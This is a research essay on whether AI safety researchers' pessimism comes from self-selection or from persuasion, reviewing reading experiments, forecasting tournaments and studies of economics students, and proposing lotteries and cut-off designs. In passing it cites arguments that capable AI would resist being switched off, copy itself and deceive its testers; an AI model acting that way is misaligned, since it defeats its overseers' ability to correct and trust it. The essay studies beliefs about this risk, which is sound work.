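One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument four out of five for compellingness while cutting their estimate from 26% to zero. Much of the movement in both directions was probably noise. The answer format added to that noise, since people who used a slider changed their estimates more often than those who typed a number, perhaps because it is hard to hit the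 same spot on a slider twice.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. People read that experts give substantial credence, such as 5%, to human extinction. A commenter suggested that people lowered their estimates towards this figure, which seems likely because the public's estimates started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%. The same sentence might have no effect on an AI researcher who already says 5%.

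Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised estimates most, ahead of arguments about dangerous new agents, which are closer to what alignment researchers work on. But if AI Impacts divided the main sample evenly, only about 45 people saw each argument, so this ranking is uncertain. The overall shift upward is uncertain too, because roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, and chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in fifteen.

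A longer and more alarming text had a clearer effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change views at all, they also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks. Afterwards these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to a risk estimate.

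The finding on safety testing is less secure than the finding about society, which comes from one question that people answered twice. On safety testing, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, always in the same order, and people may have given gloomier answers to the later ones whatever they had read. Another 718 people answered the same questions after reading neutral material and could have served as a control group, but the test of the Doomsday packet used only the change among its own readers.

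The results also depend heavily on how the investigator measures change. In a pilot study that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, 52% of people said they were moderately or much more concerned after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, more than twice the share whose estimates rose in AI Impacts' main round. Wilson's use of a different text may explain some of the gap, but people can also report feeling more concerned without being willing to change a numerical estimate.

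Field's survey included the only one of these reading experiments to use AI experts. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were an essay by Stuart Russell, a 2000s-era warning by the technologist Bill Joy that was largely about technologies other than AI, and an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the baseline. Participants rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading.

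Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. The experiment was too small to support Field's interpretation that experts' worldviews resist change. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 on the five-point scale, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a text's effect only if the text moved its readers nearly 0.7 points more than the baseline, and few five-minute readings on any subject could move a specialist that much.

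### Whether the change lasts

All of these studies measured views within minutes of exposure. The best information on whether effects last comes from *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022). In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers then said what they thought of each.

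Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of them and got 82 replies. Of those who replied, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That would still be about 43% of the original 97 if everyone who received no email or sent no reply would have said no. Fifteen percent of those who replied said the interview had caused them to do something new in their work.

The interviewer asked whether the researchers' beliefs had changed, but not in which direction, by how much, or about what, so the answers don't show that half of them became worried after one conversation. A researcher who came away thinking that the case for AI risk was weaker than expected could truthfully have said yes, as could one who had only started to think that AGI was possible. That second change is plausible, since nine of the 30 who said at some point that AGI would never happen also suggested a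 date for it in the same conversation. The interviewer had also spent an hour talking to them, and a polite respondent might have been reluctant to say that the conversation hadn't changed their beliefs.

Neither a researcher's opinion of the arguments during the interview nor their estimate of when AGI would arrive helped Gates predict who would report a lasting effect. Researchers who said at the time that they had changed their mind were much more likely to report one (a correlation of 0.49), so at least some of the immediate changes seem to have lasted, or people remembered them. There was also weak evidence that newcomers to AI safety were affected more, as at Harvard.

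None of the researchers who reported doing something new at work had said in the interview that they would be interested in alignment research. Gates calls this strange, but people may simply have read "Would you work on this?" as a question about whether their skills and current projects allowed it. A study meant to predict who will enter the field should therefore record what people do as well as what they say they might do.

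Research on conspiracy theories suggests that a single conversation can have lasting effects on belief. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which an AI system responded with evidence to the reasons believers gave, and their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. Conspiracy theories usually make checkable claims about past events, but much of the argument about AI catastrophe concerns systems that don't exist yet, so there may be less evidence to settle a doubter's particular objection.

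### Months of debate between people who disagree

A few months of exposure to the arguments might have more effect than an hour. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 forecasters, including superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament encouraged participants to forecast accurately and to write explanations that would improve other people's forecasts.

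In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's estimate.

Critics thought the tournament gave the arguments little chance to persuade participants. Participants had dozens of other questions to deal with, and one recalled that discussion declined over the months. Another did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and doubted that a couple of months of discussion was enough to absorb them.

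The institute therefore ran a smaller and more intense project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the project recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, including AI safety researchers. The institute expected this second group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants 31. Participants argued on a forum and met in pairs every two weeks to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The sceptics also did extra reading and questioned experts on AI risk.

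| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' forecasts showed no clear movement, since their median rose while their mean fell. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one changed theirs only to correct a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and none raised them.

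The median estimate fell by five points, but the reasons people gave suggest that the sceptics' arguments were not the main cause. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six who lowered their estimates credited the response of policymakers and the public. One moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, which the project counted as a catastrophe only if it led to extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. One gave no reason. Only the sixth, who had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, gave a reason that might have come from the debate. Without a comparison group that followed the same news but skipped the debate, the fall shows little about the effect of the arguments.

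Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and the sceptics and the concerned group gave closely matching accounts of both cases. They concede, however, that there may be a deeper understanding that goes beyond being able to summarise an argument and takes longer to reach.

Sceptics tended to distrust long chains of theoretical reasoning but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. One of the best cruxes the project found was whether METR or a similar group would discover, by 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 points. Much of the two groups' disagreement was about how soon the danger would arrive. When they considered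 the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, their forecasts were much closer, at 30% and 40%.

Another, simpler reason these people moved so little is that the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly, and most had already thought about the subject long enough to form firm views. The project tested the effect of further debate on committed people, so it can't show what the same 80 hours would do to a machine-learning student who had never considered the subject.

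### From an evening to a career

The table compares the studies in odds, using averages for the first two rows and medians for the others.

| Study | Exposure | Estimate before and after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | About an hour | 50.5% to 56.9% | 1.3 |
| AI Impacts, main round | One short argument | 24% to about 25.3% | 1.07 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics | 80 hours | 0.10% to 0.12% | 1.2 |
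| Rosenberg and colleagues, concerned group | 31 hours | 25% to 20% | 0.75 |

Going from the AI authors' mean of 16.2% to the safety leaders' 34% means multiplying the odds by about 2.7. That would take nearly four Harvard evenings, if each had the same effect as the first and none of the effect wore off. On these averages, a brief encounter with the arguments looks too weak to produce the field's pessimism.

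But the field doesn't recruit average listeners. The 29 people at Harvard who moved up must have risen by more than 20 points on average for the whole audience's mean to rise by 6.4. If future alignment researchers come mainly from people who respond like that, the arguments could change their beliefs a lot before they enter the field, even though the typical listener barely moves. Some of the 29 will have changed range by chance, however, since a move from 59% to 61% counts as a rise of 20 points. Only a control group could show how many people would have moved that far after a talk about something else.

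Years of alignment work also differ from a talk or a debate in more than length. A researcher sees in her own experiments whether models misbehave, and the sceptical forecasters said that demonstrations of that kind would change their minds. She has time to reconsider arguments she first rejected. Her friends, salary and reputation come to depend on the field, which could push her towards its usual opinions whether or not she learns anything.

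Other people's opinions matter to forecasters too. In both groups that Rosenberg and colleagues studied, one of the most informative questions about the risk was whether the forecasters' peers would change their minds. This could be sensible, because a respected colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. Whether or not it is sensible, taking a job in alignment gives a person new peers, which attending a lecture does not.

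Debate also can't supply evidence that nobody has yet. After four months of exchanging arguments in the 2022 tournament, the experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants generally tended to underestimate AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. A researcher who stays in the field for a decade sees many results that correct such errors, though people outside it can read about most of those results too.

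Small short-term effects don't show that years in the field have little effect, and large ones wouldn't have shown that years in the field have a large effect. An effect can fade soon after a talk, or it can start a slow change that a survey taken right after the talk would miss.

### The missing trial

None of these studies randomly assigned AI researchers to read a substantial case for or against AI risk and then checked their risk estimates a year later. Such a trial is feasible. It would need four groups, which would read the case for worry, the case against, both, or neither.

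All groups should read the same amount. If people in the "both" group read twice as much as everyone else, any difference might come from spending longer on the subject. Each participant could read two equally long packets. The "both" group would get one packet from each side, in random order. Each single-sided group would get its side's packet and one on an unrelated topic, such as the history of computer chips, and the remaining group would get two unrelated packets. *Just the Facts* (2026), another experiment on conspiracy beliefs, uses a similar control, in which some participants talk to an AI about something like cats versus dogs.

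Suppose that everyone starts at 15% on average and that these are the results a year later.

| Average risk estimate after a year (invented) | Did not read the case against | Read the case against |
|---|---|---|
| Did not read the case for | 17% | 14% |
| Read the case for | 21% | 17% |

The estimates of people who read only the case for worry rose by 6 points. Those of people who read neither case rose by 2 points, and subtracting this common drift leaves an effect of 4 points. Among people who read the case against, also reading the case for worry raised estimates by 3 points (17% instead of 14%). The average of the two effects is 3.5 points.

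The "both" group had exactly the same result as the group that read about computer chips. Each side's case moved people, but the effects cancelled out, so an investigator who had only those two groups would wrongly conclude that the arguments do nothing. Opposing effects could also have cancelled out in the 2023 forecasting project, which ended in deadlock.

Several details would avoid the problems in the existing studies:

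- Advocates of each position should write its packet, and their opponents should check it for errors. Nobody with a stake in the result should collect the answers.
- Participants should take a short test of how well they know the arguments before they read anything, so that their reaction to the reading can't colour their account of what they knew.
- Everyone should type a number in answer to the same question each time. They should give it before explaining their views, because putting a belief into words can change it. *Just the Facts* includes a condition that checks for this problem by moving the first rating.
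- The trial should measure estimates straight after the reading, after a month and after a year, to show whether the effect fades or grows.
- The analysis should keep people in the group to which chance assigned them, even if they never opened the packet. Comparing only those who finished it would bring self-selection back in.

If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, a trial with about 200 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 3 points for either case. It would need about 800 people in total still answering after a year. Detecting whether one case reduces the effect of the other by 3 points would take about 800 people in each group. If 15% of those invited took part and 30% of participants dropped out, the smaller trial would need about 7,500 invitations. Fewer people would probably agree to several hours of reading than to a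 15-minute survey, so the organisers would have to pay them properly.

AI researchers who haven't already heard the arguments would be the hardest participants to find. In Gates's interviews in early 2022, 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, and the share must be higher now. New doctoral students would be a better choice than senior researchers. People in the "neither" group will also come across the arguments during the year, which would shrink the measured effect, so the final survey should ask everyone what they have read since the study began.

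A trial like this could also provide some evidence about recruitment if the organisers ended it by offering every participant a place on an alignment course. Suppose 10 of the 200 people who read neither case accept, and 16 of the 200 who read only the case for worry. The first 10 accepted without reading either case, so about 10 of the 16 probably would have too, and the case for worry would account for the other six. Chance could easily produce a difference of six in groups this small, so the organisers would need several thousand participants to tell how many people the arguments had recruited.

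## Using cut-offs, waiting lists and assigned work as natural experiments

Investigators can't randomly assign people a career as they can something to read, but they can look for cases where something close to chance decided who does alignment work. Suppose two people apply for the last place on an alignment fellowship, the selectors rate them equally, and a coin toss decides between them. Both were worried enough to apply, and both may have been growing more worried at the time. If this happens a few hundred times and the winners later have clearly higher risk estimates than the losers, winning the place probably caused the difference.

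Economists call it a natural experiment when something like a coin toss divides people into winners and losers. It is then reasonable to assume that the two groups' worry would otherwise have changed by the same amount, because people whose worry is rising are no more likely to win than anyone else.

Nobody seems to have studied alignment researchers this way. But economists and philosophers of religion have also asked whether their colleagues held their beliefs before entering the field or acquired them there, and economists have been collecting evidence on this for decades.

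### Are economists born selfish or trained to be?

Textbook economics usually assumes that people pursue their own interests. Students who spend years with that assumption might start to act on it, or selfish people might find the subject more appealing in the first place.

In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had students play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. If both players cooperated, each got $2, and if both defected, each got $1. If only one defected, that player got $3 and the other got nothing, so defecting paid better whatever the other player did. Economics majors defected in 60.4% of their choices and other students in 38.8%. Men defected more than women, but economics majors still defected more than other students by about 17 percentage points after adjusting for sex, year of study and the rules of the game. The gap nearly vanished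 when players could promise each other that they would cooperate.

These figures show that economics students behaved differently, but not why. To test the effect of teaching, Frank and colleagues surveyed students in two introductory economics courses and an astronomy course in the first and last weeks of term. They asked about honesty, including whether the students would return a lost envelope containing $100. Answers shifted toward dishonesty most often in the economics class whose lecturer stressed game theory, less often in the other economics class, and least often in the astronomy class.

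This design follows the same people and has a comparison group, but the students had chosen their own courses. The published results also show how many students gave less honest answers, but not how much their answers changed. Frank and colleagues call their evidence on training "clearly less compelling" than their evidence of a difference. People may also not do what they say they would with a lost envelope. For *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) left real envelopes of cash in classrooms and concluded from the number returned that economics students were, if anything, less selfish than others.

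The University of Zurich's records allowed a much larger test. Every semester, students had to decide whether to add 7 Swiss francs to their fees for a loan fund and 5 francs for a fund supporting foreign students. *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) examined 96,783 of these decisions by 28,586 students. Economics students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, and other students 68.7%. In their first semester, before anyone had attended a lecture, the figures were 68.0% and 72.8%. The gap was therefore nearly 5 points at the start, compared with 7 points across all years.

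Frey and Meier found no significant effect of studying economics on giving when they compared individual students' choices with their own earlier ones, using the 7,129 students who had changed their decision at least once. A comparison between stages of the degree had suggested an effect, because economics students in the later stage were 6.9 points less likely to give, beyond the change among other students. But many students fail the exam that leads to that stage, so the later group excluded them. This selective exit probably produced the apparent effect of training, and it can mislead a comparison of veterans and newcomers in alignment in the same way.

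Frey and Meier conclude that selection explains the gap. Their evidence against a training effect is weaker than their evidence for selection because the margin of error is wide. When extended to eight semesters, their estimate for each extra semester of economics is compatible with anything from roughly halving a student's odds of giving to raising them by about a third. Students at Zurich also weren't randomly assigned to economics, although the paper's subtitle calls the study a natural experiment.

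Some students had studied economics before their first lecture. Those from high schools that specialised in the subject were 3.9 percentage points less likely to give, and Frey and Meier can't tell whether the schools made students less likely to give or attracted students who already were.

The Zurich average also combined two different groups. Students specialise after about two years. Among those whose earlier choices were on record, 73% of future economists had given to a fund, compared with 61% of future business students, so business students accounted for almost all of the selection. An average for alignment researchers could similarly combine a frightened group who study loss of control with a calmer group who make chatbots follow instructions.

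Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, used donations by University of Washington students to test whether economics classes reduce giving or whether students who give less choose economics. Bauman writes in Stand-Up Economist's *Discuss my NY Times op-ed here* that they could see the majors, economics classes and donations of 8,743 students in every quarter. Figures quoted in Overcoming Bias' *On School's Function* show that 10% of economics majors gave to an organisation called ATN, compared with almost 15% of other arts and sciences majors. Bauman and Rose found that selection explained the majors' lower giving, and that economics classes reduced later giving only among non-majors.

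That last finding suggests that training can have more effect on people who didn't seek it out. Future economics majors may already have thought like economists, so the classes had little to change. If alignment work is similar, it could greatly change the views of an engineer whose manager assigns her to it, but barely affect a volunteer who was already worried about AI risk.

But donations may have been a poor measure of selfishness. The blog Offsetting Behaviour describes ATN as a lobby group on tuition fees and student aid, and the other recipient, WashPIRG, as devoted to public interest activism. Overcoming Bias calls them leftist political groups. A student who stopped giving might have changed her politics and remained as generous as before. Measuring worry about AI by donations to safety charities would have the same problem, since a donor can lose faith in a charity and still be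 just as worried about AI.

### The Chinese cut-off

The study closest to random assignment comes from China. Lin (2022), in *Three Essays on Development in China*, reports work with Binkai Chen and Ao Wang at a university where many students want to study economics or business. Applicants rank up to six subjects, and their scores in the national entrance exam largely determine which one they get. The team surveyed 989 students who had ranked economics or business first and scored close to the cut-off for admission. Of these, 493 got in and the rest studied something else.

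The students played games for money. In one, a player split 500 yuan with a stranger who had no say. Players gave away about 190 yuan on average, and studying economics made no significant difference. Other students predicted how much the players would give. Those who had narrowly missed getting into economics were fairly accurate, while those who had narrowly got in expected players to give less than they did. In another game, players could send money to a partner, who received three times as much and could return some of it. Economics students sent about 10% less, apparently because they expected less back.

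Lin then made the comparison that most earlier studies had relied on, by adding students who had entered the university by other routes and no longer adjusting for how strongly students had preferred economics. The results reversed, and economics students now seemed less generous but no more cynical about others. A researcher using only this comparison would have wrongly attributed the difference in generosity to studying economics, when it came from selection, and would have missed the change in beliefs that the course did cause.

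First-year students, who had taken only three months of classes, showed little difference in their predictions, and older students showed more, as we would expect if teaching caused the difference. But each student played only some roles, so fewer than 400 people contributed to most comparisons of generosity and trust, and Lin warns that these estimates are imprecise. Students above the cut-off had also ranked slightly higher at school.

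Two other recent studies disagree about whether training changes students. A team at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that included Daniele Girardi tested students before and after they took economics courses. In *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, Girardi says the courses didn't seem to affect their preferences or policy views significantly. Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025), in *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, compared first-term and final-term students in Berlin, 218 in all. New business students were about twice as likely as new social work students to keep all the money in a sharing game, and final-term business students were three times as likely. They conclude that selection and training contribute about equally. But the first-term and final-term students were different people. The same kind of comparison had been misleading at Zurich,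 as Frey and Meier found when they followed individual students.

The economics research therefore supports selection more consistently than it supports training. Where training has an effect, Lin's results suggest that it may change what students expect of other people more than how they behave themselves. Alignment work could similarly lower a researcher's confidence in the companies building AI, which would raise her risk estimate even if her view of how hard AI systems are to control stayed the same. A study that measured only the overall estimate would miss the reason for the change, so it should also measure how likely participants think companies are to stop when a test goes badly.

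Lin's study also helps with a problem raised by Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024), that a course may make people more willing to admit selfish motives without making them more selfish. Joining alignment could likewise make someone more willing to state a high risk estimate, such as 30%, without changing what they believe. Lin paid students for accurate predictions, so they had a reason to report what they really expected. Investigators can't pay people for correctly predicting human extinction, but they could pay for accurate forecasts that can be checked within a year, such as how often the next generation of models will deceive its testers. If new researchers' risk estimates rise but these forecasts don't, the researchers may have changed only what they are willing to say.

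### Philosophers who believe in God

Like alignment researchers, philosophers of religion study whether a claim is true, and they accept that claim much more often than colleagues outside their field do. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) summarises three earlier surveys in which 60% to 73% of philosophers of religion believed in God, compared with 12% to 24% of other philosophers.

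De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion what they believed, why they had chosen the subject and whether their beliefs had changed. Eighty-five (61%) were theists, 25 were atheists and eight were agnostics. About 44% gave their religious upbringing, identity or experience as a reason for specialising. Seventeen had gone from belief to nonbelief, often as undergraduates, and 13 had gone the other way.

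De Cruz also reports how many of the current theists, atheists and agnostics had switched sides. The following numbers hold if everyone else in those groups started on the side they are on now.

| | Theist now | Atheist or agnostic now |
|---|---|---|
| Believer before | 74 | 12 |
| Nonbeliever before | 11 | 21 |

Of the 32 philosophers who started as nonbelievers, 11 (34%) came to believe, while only 12 of the 86 who started as believers (14%) lost their belief. Grouping the same people by their present belief seems to suggest instead that philosophy undermines faith, because 36% of present nonbelievers used to believe (the paper gives 33%, which doesn't match its own counts), while only 13% of present theists used to be nonbelievers. De Cruz notes that this second difference is statistically significant, but it arises mainly because so many of these philosophers were believers to begin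 with.

It would be easy to make a similar mistake about alignment. If a third of the field's optimists used to be pessimists, we could not conclude that the work reassures people without knowing how many pessimists there were at the start.

Of the 118 people in the table, 86 started as believers and 85 are believers now, so there was almost no net conversion. Selection is the natural explanation for the majority, since it existed from the start. But the survey had no comparison group, and philosophers in other specialities may have been losing their faith in the meantime. If so, part of the gap between them and philosophers of religion developed later, even though the share of believers among philosophers of religion barely changed. The survey also missed people who gave up the subject along with their religion, and it relied on respondents' memories of what they used to believe.

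De Cruz does not infer a cause from the link between the speciality and belief. Chance did not decide who became a philosopher of religion, so these histories can't separate self-selection from belief change as the Chinese cut-off did. An equivalent study of alignment would need a case where only some of the people who wanted the same work got it.

### A lottery among equally rated applicants

A fellowship could deliberately leave some of its admissions to chance. The selectors would accept the applicants they are sure they want, reject those they are sure they don't want, and draw lots for the remaining places among applicants whose scores are too close to separate. Everyone in the draw would give a risk estimate before it took place and again two years later.

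The simplest comparison is between all the winners and all the losers, whatever they did afterwards. It measures the effect of being offered a place, which will be smaller than the effect of the work because some winners drop out and some losers join the field by another route, such as a rival fellowship or a job at an AI company.

Suppose that 80% of winners and 30% of losers end up doing alignment work, and that two years later the winners average 29% and the losers 27%. The offer raised risk estimates by 2 points, but it changed what only half of the people did. If the offer affects views only by getting people into the work, we can recover the effect of the work:

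**effect of the work = difference between winners and losers ÷ difference in the share who do the work**

Here that is 2 ÷ 0.5, or 4 points. It applies to people who would enter the field if they won the draw and stay out if they lost. It doesn't cover the most determined applicants, who would find a way in regardless, or the outstanding ones, who were never in the draw. Those two groups may include many of the field's future leaders.

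The calculation also fails if losing the draw changes people's views directly. A rejected applicant might decide that AI risk was never such a serious problem. The losers' estimates would then fall, and the work would seem to have made the winners more worried. Comparing both groups with applicants who withdrew before the draw might reveal this, though people who withdraw also differ from the others in other ways.

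A fellowship lottery starts after most of the persuasion has taken place, so it measures belief change on the job. Investigators could get closer to first exposure by studying introductory courses and university reading groups, whose applicants often know much less. If a course is full, the organisers could randomise the waiting list, offering some people a place this term and the others one next term. Organisers may find this easier to accept than a lottery, because nobody loses a place for good. But the comparison ends when the second group starts, and it works only if the order is random, since a list in order of application puts the keenest people first.

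### Applicants just above and just below the line

Many programmes would refuse to hold a lottery but already score their applicants. If the pass mark is 70, applicants who scored 69 and 70 are probably very similar, so investigators can compare what happens to them afterwards. Economists call this a regression discontinuity. It measures the effect of admission on people near the pass mark, which may differ from the effect on people who scored 95.

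The main danger is that worried applicants may score higher, because selectors look for commitment to reducing AI risk and a frightened applicant may seem more committed than a doubtful one. Suppose each extra point of score goes with a risk estimate half a point higher. Applicants who scored in the 70s average about 10 points more than those who scored in the 60s, so their risk estimates would average about 5 points higher even if the fellowship had no effect.

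A narrower band would shrink this error. Among applicants within 2 points of the pass mark, the two groups' average scores would differ by about 2 and their risk estimates by about 1, but few applicants would be left. The usual solution is to keep the wider band, plot later risk estimates against scores, fit a line on each side of the pass mark, and measure the jump between the two lines at the mark. This removes the error caused by worry rising steadily with score. But if scores are evenly spread across the band, this method needs about four times as many people as a lottery to give an equally precise estimate.

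Fitting lines won't help if selectors move particular people across the pass mark. With a pass mark of 70, a reviewer impressed by an applicant's urgency may raise a 69 to a 70. People just above the mark would then be more worried than those just below it, however narrow the band of scores. Investigators can look for a shortage of 69s and check whether risk estimates from before the decision already jump at the pass mark. It is better to prevent the problem by having the programme finalise scores before anyone chooses the pass mark.

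Lin's cut-off avoided much of this trouble because the students' places depended on a national exam unrelated to generosity. Fellowship selection often involves interviews and mentors choosing whom to work with, so a score of 70 may improve an applicant's chances without guaranteeing a place. If reaching 70 raises the chance of doing alignment work from 30% to 80%, the investigator has to divide the jump by 0.5, as in the lottery.

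### Staff who did not ask for safety work

Both fellowship designs study people who applied. A reorganisation inside an AI company could show how safety work affects the beliefs of people who did not choose it. If the company closed a product team and moved its 20 engineers to testing models for dangerous behaviour, investigators could compare the change in their risk estimates with the change among engineers on similar product teams that were not reorganised.

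Studying engineers assigned to alignment work would estimate its effect on ordinary AI engineers. If Bauman and Rose's pattern holds here, that effect could be larger than the effect on volunteers, so the estimate wouldn't show how much of the present field's pessimism came from the job. It would still be useful for showing whether people with no particular prior interest in AI risk become worried when they see the evidence up close. A reorganisation that moved safety staff onto products would be just as useful, because it would show whether their worry fades when they stop doing the work.

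Managers rarely choose at random whom to reassign, however. They may move engineers who have shown an interest in safety, and those who think the subject is nonsense may resign or negotiate a transfer. Investigators should therefore count everyone on the original team, including those who never started the new work. They should also find out why the company reorganised. If it expanded its safety work after an alarming incident, the incident could have frightened the whole staff, perhaps especially those closest to it.

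Too few people move, and they move together. Twenty engineers who share a manager, a lunch table and the same misbehaving model are not 20 independent cases, since one persuasive colleague could change all their minds. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of people by a factor that depends on how alike teammates are:

**factor = 1 + (team size − 1) × share of the variation that lies between teams**

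If a tenth of the variation in people's answers lies between teams, the effective sample size for teams of 20 is the number of people divided by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Forty engineers on two teams would then provide about as much information as 14 unconnected people. Nobody at the company should see employees' individual answers.

### How many people these studies need

An effect of 5 points is a sensible target to detect. It is about a quarter of the gap between the safety leaders and the AI authors, so we would learn little about the source of the gap from a study that couldn't detect it. The number of people needed depends on how much individual estimates vary. Among the 59 safety leaders in February 2026, the standard deviation was 24.2 points.

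Investigators usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and no more than a 5% chance of announcing one that doesn't exist. For two groups of equal size, this requires:

**people in each group ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²**

With these figures, that is 15.7 × (24.2 ÷ 5)², or about 370 people in each group who are still answering at the end.

Asking everyone for a risk estimate before the draw greatly reduces the number of people the study needs. Most of the variation between people exists before the draw, and investigators can remove the part that the first answer predicts. If the correlation between the first and later answers is *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.8 gives 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so about 130 people in each group would be enough. The 0.8 is an assumption, and people whose views are still forming may answer less consistently.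 At a correlation of 0.5, the study would need about 275 people in each group.

Each design's weaknesses push the number back up. Every row of this table except the first assumes a baseline answer with a correlation of 0.8.

| Study of a 5-point effect of the work | People in each group |
|---|---|
| Lottery that everyone obeys, no baseline answer | 370 |
| Lottery that everyone obeys | 130 |
| Lottery in which 80% of winners and 30% of losers do the work | 530 |
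| Strict score cut-off, with a line fitted on each side | 530 |
| Reassignment in teams of 20 | 380 |

When the offer changes what only half of the people do, a 5-point effect of the work appears as a 2.5-point difference between winners and losers, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. A cut-off that merely improved people's chances by the same amount would need about 2,100 people on each side. The reassignment study would need about 19 teams to move and 19 to stay, which is more than a single reorganisation is likely to provide.

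These are large numbers for a small field. Even 130 people in one group is slightly more than the roughly 125 alignment researchers whom Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed. A large alignment fellowship takes about a hundred people at a time, and the selectors would be sure about most of them. If each round filled 30 places by lottery from 60 applicants, a single round would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it were about 10 points or more, even if everyone kept to the result of the draw. A measured difference of zero would be compatible with anything from a 7-point rise to a 7-point fall, so it would not show that the fellowship had changed nobody's mind.

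Rejected applicants can make up some of the shortfall, because there are usually many more of them. If 120 equally rated people enter the draw for 30 places and investigators follow all of them, each round is as informative as one with 45 winners and 45 losers. Three rounds would then be enough to detect a 5-point effect if all the winners and none of the losers did the work. If 80% of winners and 30% of losers did it, 12 rounds would be needed, or six years at two rounds a year. Four fellowships that ran the same lottery and asked the same question could finish recruiting in 18 months.

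## Whether either answer tells us if the pessimists are right

Even if one of these lotteries showed where the field's extra worry comes from, it wouldn't settle whether the pessimists are right, because a field can fill up with convinced people whether or not the argument that convinced them is good. Many people would still treat the result as a verdict on AI risk. Critics would say that self-selection discredits the pessimists, and supporters would say that persuasion vindicates them.

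### How stopping early leaves only believers

*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length the economist Philip Trammell's account of how this can happen. People meet an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money, and hear a first round of arguments for it. Each person judges the strength of the arguments with some random error. Those who find them unconvincing usually stop there. The others raise their remaining objections, hear a second round of arguments in reply, and decide again whether to go on. After a few rounds, most of the people left are believers, because the deeper arguments reached only people who had found the earlier ones convincing.

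Suppose the case for AI catastrophe has ten steps and depends on all of them, and that 80% of people accept each step, whatever they thought of the others. Of 1,000 people who start, 800 accept the first step, 640 also accept the second, and so on. About 107 people (0.8¹⁰, or about 11%) accept all ten and are convinced. Another 27 accept the first nine but reject the last.

| What people do (invented) | Heard all ten steps | Believers among them |
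|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first step they reject | 134 | 107 (80%) |
| Hear the whole case regardless | 1,000 | 107 (11%) |

Both rows have the same number of believers. In the first row, the believers can truthfully say that most people who know the whole case accept it, but only because the other 866 people, who would all have rejected it, stopped listening before the end.

Trammell also explains why the sceptics look unimpressive. They leave at different points, 200 of them at the first step, 160 at the second and 27 at the tenth. Someone who leaves at the fourth step rejects a claim that 80% of people accept. The believers can therefore consider the sceptics one at a time and find that each has made what most people consider a mistake. Trammell calls this an "extremely secure-feeling position". Yet if everyone heard the whole case and voted on each step separately, all ten steps would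 pass by 80 to 20, while the conclusion would fail by 89 to 11. Smaller steps make the believers feel even safer. With 43 steps, each accepted by 95% of people, about 11% still reach the end, but 95% think that any particular sceptic's objection is wrong.

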